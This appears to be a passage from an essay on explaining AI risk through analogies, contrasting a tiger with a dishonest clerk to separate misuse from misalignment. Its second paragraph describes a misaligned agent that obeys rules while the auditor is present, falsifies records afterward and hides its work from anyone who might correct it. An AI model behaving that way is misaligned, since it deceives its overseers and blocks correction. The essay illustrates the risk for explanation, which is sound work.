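Animal comparisons almost rule out misuse, because nobody suspects that a tiger was ordered to kill its keeper. Employee comparisons leave misuse open. If a clerk empties a company's account, a manager may have told him to do it, a rival may have bribed him, or he may have acted for himself. The first two cases resemble misuse, in which an AI system obeys a harmful order or an outsider takes it over, and only the third resembles misalignment. Someone who hears that AI is like an untrustworthy employee may picture any of the three. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that many people would blame a human rather than the AI.

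If the speaker says which clerk is meant, though, the employee illustrates misalignment better than the tiger does. Most people have worked with others and know that following a crooked order is different from stealing on one's own initiative. Unlike a tiger, a clerk also understands the rules, and can follow them while the auditor is in the building and falsify the books afterwards. But people usually expect a dishonest clerk to want money, and a sceptic can point out that software has no use for it. The speaker therefore also has to explain the motive, for instance by describing a clerk who takes nothing for himself but has misunderstood the company's purpose and hides his work from anyone who might correct him.
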